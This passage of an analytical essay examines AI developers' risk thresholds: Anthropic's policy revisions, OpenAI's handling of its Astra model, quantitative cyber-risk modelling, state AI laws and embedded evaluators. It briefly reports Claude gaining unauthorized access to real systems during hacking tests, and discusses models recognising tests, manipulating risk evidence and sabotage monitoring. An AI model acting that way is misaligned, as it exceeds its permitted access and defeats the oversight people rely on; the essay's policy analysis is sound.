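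This is an impressive result, although Anthropic chose the comparison and graded it. Beating the best entry in each contest is also slightly different from beating all the entrants combined, since 100 people might find 30 different weaknesses while a machine finds only one, even if it is a very good find. Anthropic judged that the system's findings were more substantial overall, which was the test it had set in February.

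Anthropic had promised an inventory of what a research environment with extreme security would need, with a first estimate of costs. On May 5, ten days before it was due, Anthropic postponed the deadline by four and a half months. It said its staff were more useful working on its broader security goal, and that it had come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. Improving security this year may well be wiser than planning for extreme security. But the change came so close to the deadline that outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic had changed its priorities or was running late. When it reported success in October, it added that it had not focused on the matching physical security.

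The alignment goal had the least satisfactory ending. Anthropic promised to keep the public version of Claude's constitution, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave, up to date. It also promised to check its training data against the constitution, test Claude's behavior with methods that included studying the model's internal workings, and "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that the model was safe.

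In July Anthropic changed the start of the 90-day limit for updating its public constitution from the internal update to the deployment of a model trained on the new text. It called this a clarification. If the company rewrote the document on January 1 and deployed the model on June 1, the public version would be due at the start of April under the old wording and at the end of August under the new wording.

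On October 19, eighteen days after the deadline, Anthropic retired the whole goal. It had done most of the work, but the red-teaming was less extensive than it had intended. It had also stopped routine checks of the training data because they found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. That is a fair reason to drop a duplicate check if the existing reviews are good, but both kinds of review could miss the same problem. Anthropic wrote that it was still thinking about which alignment goals would be most effective, and it left the Roadmap without a dated alignment goal.

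### Met by expectation

In autumn 2026 Anthropic had to warn investors about risks to its business, and the warnings covered its AI-research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the document Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator. On October 26 Anthropic warned that it might not notice a major acceleration in its progress until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold.

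Anthropic based the determination on its overall pace and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had judged, though with uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to act on a pace it "observes or expects". Acting on a forecast is sensible here because a developer that waits for a measured doubling may discover it long after the dangerous period has begun.

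The announcement is also evidence that the earlier revisions were not made only to avoid crossing the threshold. A company with that sole aim would have been unlikely to declare the threshold met in a legal document, on the basis of a forecast. The announcement fits Anthropic's claim that a company is more willing to admit crossing a threshold when the consequences are milder, but it might equally mean that the models had improved so much that denial was no longer credible.

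The consequences were milder than under the old promise. Anthropic wrote that it was "evaluating the implications". Version 3.4 requires an outside review of any Risk Report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. It also sets out plans for this stage, including stronger security, systematic tests of Claude's behavior, and records of all critical AI development, which other AI systems would search for signs of sabotage. The Roadmap did not require those records until January 1, 2027, seven weeks after the announcement. That date is consistent with the determination, which was about future models, but Anthropic had little time left to finish before those models arrived.

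On November 30, Anthropic, which had dropped its promise to pause, announced a delay, but reports differ on what it delayed. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, until at least January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it paused the general release of new advanced models. The difference matters for this threshold because a finished but unreleased model can still speed up research inside the company.

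Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If Anthropic produced a new model every three months and each had to wait for the one before it, the delay would lengthen the cycle by about 15 percent. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said the waiting period could grow.

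In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that accompanied the announcement, Amodei still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. He argues for going slowly enough to be safe, and proposes laws that would include speed limits for all developers. Williams and Freund had written in March that Anthropic's argument about collective action should lead it to push harder for regulation, so his proposal was a step in the direction they wanted.

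The delay partly answers the critics who expected no restraint once the promise was gone. But Amodei presents it as voluntary, and a later chief executive, or Amodei himself under more pressure, could decide differently. The delay also raises a question about the reasoning behind version 3.0. Anthropic had argued that a company that stopped alone would fall behind, yet its shares rose on the news, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Anthropic could evidently afford a short pause, though a single day's trading cannot show what a long one would cost.

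### OpenAI's two rules

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI rated each model's danger as low, medium, high or critical in several areas, both before and after safeguards. It could release a model only if the score after safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that score was high or lower.

A new version in April 2025 replaced the scores with two thresholds. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical, so the framework required it to halt further development of any model at that level until it had.

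The 2023 and 2025 rules require different evidence. Suppose a model can break into well-defended computer systems without help, and its developer locks it in an isolated network. Under the 2023 rule, someone had to show that the precautions had reduced the danger to high. Under the 2025 rule, work has to stop at once if nobody has written a Critical standard, but it may resume when the company has written one and met it. The 2025 rule is clearer about when to stop, but the 2023 rule was more demanding about when to start again, at least if the people scoring the risk were honest and skilled.

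### Astra

On the night of August 6, 2026, after a few days of testing its then-unreleased model Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had not confirmed that Astra could do either, so it acted while still uncertain, as Anthropic had with ASL-3.

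OpenAI tightened security for Astra and similar models by isolating test environments, restricting access to networks and tools, and encrypting the model's weights more strongly. It extended automatic monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training and testing. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and can alert security staff to interrupt dangerous activity. OpenAI promised to have government agencies and selected safety organizations test the model, and it paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

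A security incident at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, prompted a two-week pause in training that summer. OpenAI stated that Astra had not been involved in it, so the pause is not evidence that the Critical threshold stopped anything. If anything, it suggests that a company will stop more completely after visible harm than after a worrying test result.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after the announcement. It has since rated the model Critical in cybersecurity.

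There is a fairly strong case that the threshold worked. OpenAI had defined the danger in advance, looked for it, and told the public within a day of reaching its conclusion. No accident involving Astra had forced it to. Staff lost access to a valuable model until their work met the new requirements, and OpenAI extended monitoring to training, where an unsafe model could do harm before any customer used it. The announcement is also some evidence against the theory that companies will not declare a threshold that could seriously disrupt their work, since on paper this one could have stopped the whole project.

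OpenAI arguably relaxed its 2025 rule, which called for a "halt", by pausing only the activities that fell short of its new requirements. It described the measures as a way for "further development of this model" to happen safely, so it planned to continue development. To do so under the 2025 rule, it needed to have specified a Critical standard by August 7. The announcement lists types of security control, but it does not give a Critical standard or explain how anyone would test whether the controls were strong enough.

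OpenAI could argue in its defense that "cannot rule out" is weaker than "has reached", so the duty to halt had not yet begun. That reading would make the rule much less useful, because continuing is most dangerous when nobody knows what the model can do. The defense also no longer applied once OpenAI had rated the model Critical. OpenAI could also argue that the framework required it to specify a standard but not to publish one. If the company had a detailed internal document on August 7, it followed the rule, but outsiders had to trust that it had.

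The threshold seems to have worked well as a trigger for precautions but poorly as a reason to stop work. The same company set the limit, judged whether the model had reached it, wrote the new requirements and decided when work could continue. Lawrence Mulloy had similar powers at NASA, where he imposed a launch constraint on the space shuttle and then waived it six times. The comparison is unfair to OpenAI in one respect, because OpenAI substantially changed how it handled Astra, while NASA flew with the same faulty joint each time.

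A dated copy of OpenAI's Critical standard, with the tests that Astra's safeguards had to pass, would settle most of the argument over whether OpenAI kept its promise. If OpenAI wrote the standard before August 7, it followed its rule. If it wrote the standard between August 7 and September 3, it continued some work it had promised to halt, but had a standard before customers received the model. A standard that first appears in a later rewrite of the framework could guide decisions about the next model but would not show that OpenAI had kept its promise with Astra.

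## Can AI risk thresholds be measured and enforced?

Nobody can yet measure the risk from an AI model well enough to enforce a numerical limit on it. Researchers have estimated some AI risks numerically, but one of the most detailed studies advises against basing decisions on these estimates. Governments can enforce narrower requirements by fining developers that hide incidents or break their own published rules. Outside evaluators see far more evidence than they did a year ago, but companies can still remove some of it from the evaluators' published reports.

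### Why companies measure abilities instead of risk

A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. A risk threshold limits the probability and size of the harm that might follow. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's yearly risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A risk threshold for AI might be that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point.

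A developer can test a model's capabilities in days or weeks. To estimate the risk, it would also need to know how many people would misuse the model, how often they would get past the safeguards, and how much damage they would have done without the model. Companies mostly leave these estimates out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found minimal detail in OpenAI's framework on how the company judges the severity and probability of harm, and recommended explicit estimates of both for every risk.

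Nobody can tell whether a capability threshold is set at the right level. The same hacking ability is more dangerous in a model that anyone can download than in one whose users a company watches closely.

Koessler and colleagues therefore propose using both. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which abilities would push the risk past that limit, and make its everyday decisions by testing for those abilities. The NRC's surrogate measures for reactors work in a similar way. Setting the limit beforehand makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk a finished model poses is acceptable. But a limit also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates, so they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits.

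### Putting numbers on ransomware

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to supply the missing estimates for nine kinds of cyberattack. In one, criminals break into a small company through a flaw in its public-facing software, steal its data, encrypt its files and demand money. The model multiplies the number of criminal groups, the attacks each group attempts in a year, the share that succeed, and the damage from each success. Attackers have to complete every step to succeed, so the model multiplies the success rates of the steps to get the share that succeed. If attackers get in 20 percent of the time, run their program in half of those cases, and encrypt the files in 40 percent of the cases where the program runs, they succeed 4 percent of the time.

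The numbers below are invented, but the method is the same.

| Share of a hacking test that AI can solve | Groups | Attacks per group | Success rate | Damage per success | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 | 4% | $500,000 | $100 million |
| Half | 110 | 55 | 4.4% | $500,000 | $133 million |
| All | 120 | 60 | 5% | $550,000 | $198 million |

No single quantity rises by more than a quarter, but together the increases nearly double the damage. If a regulator had set the limit at $150 million, the capability threshold would lie between solving half of the test and solving all of it.

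For the real models, Murray and colleagues estimated the damage without AI from crime data, case studies and expert advice. The effect of AI was harder to estimate. For one of the nine scenarios, they asked nine cybersecurity experts how each quantity would change if criminals had an AI that could solve a particular test problem. The experts answered, discussed their disagreements and answered again. The researchers also had language models stand in for the experts, which was much cheaper but produced lower estimates of total risk. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time raised the expected damage.

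Murray and colleagues do not recommend using their exact numbers for decisions. If each of the four quantities could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, the total could be wrong by a factor of about four. The $133 million in the table might then be $33 million or $530 million, so a regulator could not tell whether the risk was above or below a limit of $150 million. Comparisons between rows are more reliable than any of the totals, as with reactors.

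Better estimates might eventually show how much a safeguard reduces risk, which a capability test cannot. These nine models do not do that yet because they assume criminals have full access to an AI's dangerous abilities.

Hacking is also easier to measure than most AI risks, since criminals do it every day and leave records. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that many possible harms from advanced AI have never happened and that nobody has imagined some of them. It proposes alternating between inventing plausible catastrophes and estimating their probability and cost. That would make the assumptions easier to criticize, although the total risk estimate would still leave out any harm nobody had thought of.

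### How low is "very low"?

Anthropic rates its risks in words. The February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) called the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk from sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that risk management standards allow ratings in words. A false number would be worse, but readers can interpret the same words quite differently.

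In the August edition, Anthropic judged it "very unlikely" that its models had severe, pervasive harmful goals that nobody had noticed, and "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent a catastrophe if they did. A reader who takes these phrases to mean 1 percent and 60 percent would calculate a risk of up to 0.4 percent, while one who takes them to mean 5 percent and 55 percent would calculate more than 2 percent. Either reader might call the risk low, but both figures would exceed a limit of one in 10,000.

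Anthropic's reports also distinguish between the risk the company adds to that already posed by other developers' models and the risk if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. If five companies sell equally dangerous models and a criminal needs only one, each company can correctly report that withdrawing its own model would barely reduce the danger. All five could therefore meet a limit that covers only added risk, even if together they have made a disaster likely. Measuring the risk if every developer behaved the same way avoids this problem, but no company can lower the industry's risk very far by itself.

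### Tests that stop working

A company could avoid estimating risk by tying its threshold to a test score. Cybench, one of the tests that Murray and colleagues used, consists of 40 hacking puzzles. In May 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent of them. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, solved about 20 percent, and Claude 4.5 solved about 60 percent later that year. A threshold of 50 percent would have looked fairly distant in February and been out of date by December.

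A test also stops being informative once models can solve nearly all of it. By August 2026 this had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's commentary on ai.rud.is. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It concluded from other evidence that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks.

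Harder tests help for a while. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) rates models by the length of the tasks they complete in half of attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new tasks, and the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a test made of 100-hour tasks would go from too hard to half solved in about seven months. Someone also has to build the test and pay skilled people to spend 100 hours on each task for comparison.

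Lawmakers have mostly used computing power instead, because developers can estimate it before training begins. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Koessler and colleagues call computing power a very imperfect stand-in for risk and recommend it only for deciding which models deserve a closer look. It also becomes a less accurate measure over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, then two years later a developer can match a model that was exactly at the limit with a ninth of the computing power.

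Anthropic has stopped trying to name the decisive tests in advance. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it says it cannot yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and asks for strong arguments instead. This avoids relying on an outdated test but leaves more room for judgment, and Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument.

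### Fifteen years without a catastrophe

Waiting for accidents cannot settle the matter either. Suppose five developers have each run advanced models for three years without a catastrophe, which makes 15 developer-years. If catastrophes happen at random at a constant rate *r* per developer each year, the chance of seeing none in that time is e^(−15*r*). This falls to 5 percent when *r* is 0.2:

e^(−15 × 0.2) = e^(−3) ≈ 0.05

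A record of 15 developer-years without a catastrophe is compatible, by the usual statistical standard, with a rate as high as about 20 percent a year, or one catastrophe per developer every five years. To show by the same standard that the rate is below one in 10,000 a year, the industry would need 30,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, which would take ten developers 3,000 years. Even this calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that the models of 2023 and 2026 are equally dangerous.

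Smaller incidents are more common, but the number found depends on how thoroughly people search. On July 30, 2026, after searching about 141,000 test records, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests of its hacking ability. The testers had told the model it was in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a fourth case in August while gathering files to share with METR, in records that the first search had missed. The company then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

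The wider search is reassuring, though Claude itself did much of the reviewing. Dividing four incidents by 481 million records would give a tiny but nearly meaningless rate, because most of the records showed no sign of an internet connection. Public databases, by contrast, include too much. An incident monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, flagged an entry about Anthropic's own risk report, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), as a possible future harm. A company that publishes its worries may therefore look more dangerous in such a database than one that keeps quiet.

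### What can governments punish?

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required developers of the largest models to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must explain any important change to the framework within 30 days and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

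SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, but it does not state what probability of one is acceptable, so it contains only half of a risk threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, explains that the law is meant to produce evidence for later rules. The law lets companies design their own precautions and gives public bodies some power to check them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also defends this approach, arguing that detailed rules would soon be out of date. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators gave up stronger safety and liability provisions after the industry lobbied against them.

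New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. It requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has passed a similar law.

The European Union can impose much larger fines. Developers of models above its computing threshold must assess and reduce the risks, and they can show that they have done so by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, 3 percent is $300 million. California's maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, equals about 53 minutes of that company's revenue. If delaying a product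 by a week to complete the promised tests costs more than $1 million, California's fine alone will not give the company enough reason to wait, although the risk of bad publicity might.

Companies also have some choice about which promises a state can enforce. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet Californian and European requirements, separate from its Preparedness Framework, which includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Nathan Calvin complains that this document is weaker than Anthropic's main policy and contains nothing binding on models the company uses internally. Dario Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

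A company has ordinary reasons to write a separate legal document, since the law covers subjects that its voluntary policy does not. But a company that breaks a promise found only in its voluntary policy has probably not broken the framework that California enforces. The American states that chose their own road-death targets had a similar advantage. The law still improves on the earlier pledges, because a company now risks a fine if it silently changes its legal framework or lies about following it.

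### Evaluators inside the building

Someone also has to check whether the companies are telling the truth. METR has reviewed Anthropic's work several times in 2026, and the terms of those reviews changed considerably within a few months.

| Published | What METR could examine | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September 1 | Test scores, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days with the model | Could review and edit it, with METR's approval of the final version |
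| October 20 | The internal version of the August Risk Report | Could block or redact it, but did neither |
| November 5 | Extensive internal data | Could redact it, and removed most of the best evidence |

In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic's rating of the risk as low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm and to a lesser degree because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A low rating based mainly on limited capability will not last, because the models keep becoming more capable.

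The deeper review in November gave METR more evidence but let it show the public less. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. That is useful, but readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. Both organizations were also unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence, so other experts might have helped.

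On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-level access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and desks. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions of certain sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

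Sam Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would match this access. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, which it called a first phase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. The agreements may satisfy a weaker pledge about outside auditors that companies made in an accord with the White House. If OpenAI now measures itself against that pledge, it lowered its standard within about nine weeks of Altman's promise.

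Amodei has compared the embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Some of METR's staff also have close social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR acknowledges, and it works in a building that hosts some of them. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the legal standard of independence for accountants.

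Gyges is right about authority, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. The charge about independence is less convincing when applied to METR's work so far. METR criticized the August report plainly. In May, METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research, and it expected the company to revise the public version. Outside review can also help before the reviewer reads anything, since Anthropic found the fourth hacking incident while preparing files for METR. These are reasons to think well of the current evaluators, but a company could choose more agreeable ones next year.

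### How far do the older cases apply?

Nuclear power is the closest comparison, because its engineers also have too few accidents to estimate risk from past rates, so they have to calculate it. But a pump works the same whether or not it is being inspected, while an AI model may recognize a test and behave differently. Engineers programmed Volkswagen's diesel cars to recognize emissions tests, but AI developers may not know whether their own model behaves differently when tested. Anthropic's policy also allows for the possibility that AI will do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and could manipulate the evidence.

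Developers also get closer to their capability thresholds by building what customers want. Companies pay for an AI that finds flaws in software, and the same ability helps criminals break in. Crossing a threshold is therefore different from missing a safety target such as a hospital's infection rate, because the developer may have intended to build a model that capable. The developer fails if it continues without adequate safeguards. Fining it for crossing the threshold would mainly encourage weak tests, much as China's death ceilings encouraged low counts. It would have less reason to avoid finding out that its model had crossed the threshold if it were fined instead for lacking adequate safeguards or for announcing the crossing late.

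AI policies and models also change faster. The NRC's safety goals have stayed the same since 1986, while Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. On November 5, METR published its verdict on whether the models of July 15 had crossed the threshold for automated research, just over 16 weeks after that date. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the length of task models could complete doubled in about that time. Methods that suit road safety, such as comparing five-year averages or revising a target once a decade, are too slow for AI.

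The lessons about record-keeping and independent checks apply better to AI, because they do not depend on knowing the risk. Keeping old versions of a policy matters more when there are nine of them. AI regulators can also do something similar to the Swedish planners, who measured conditions on the road instead of waiting for deaths. Even if a regulator cannot estimate the chance of a biological attack, it can check whether the filters meant to prevent one are switched on.

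AI risk thresholds are not always enforced. Anthropic first released models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover its contractors' conversations until April 2026. Nobody had decided to break the rule, and the company disclosed the gap itself, but it had gone unnoticed for eleven months. An evaluator who had read only the policy would also have missed the gap, but a random check of the company's logs might have found it. If the filters are off in one conversation in 100, a random sample of 300 conversations will include at least one unfiltered conversation about 95 percent of the time.
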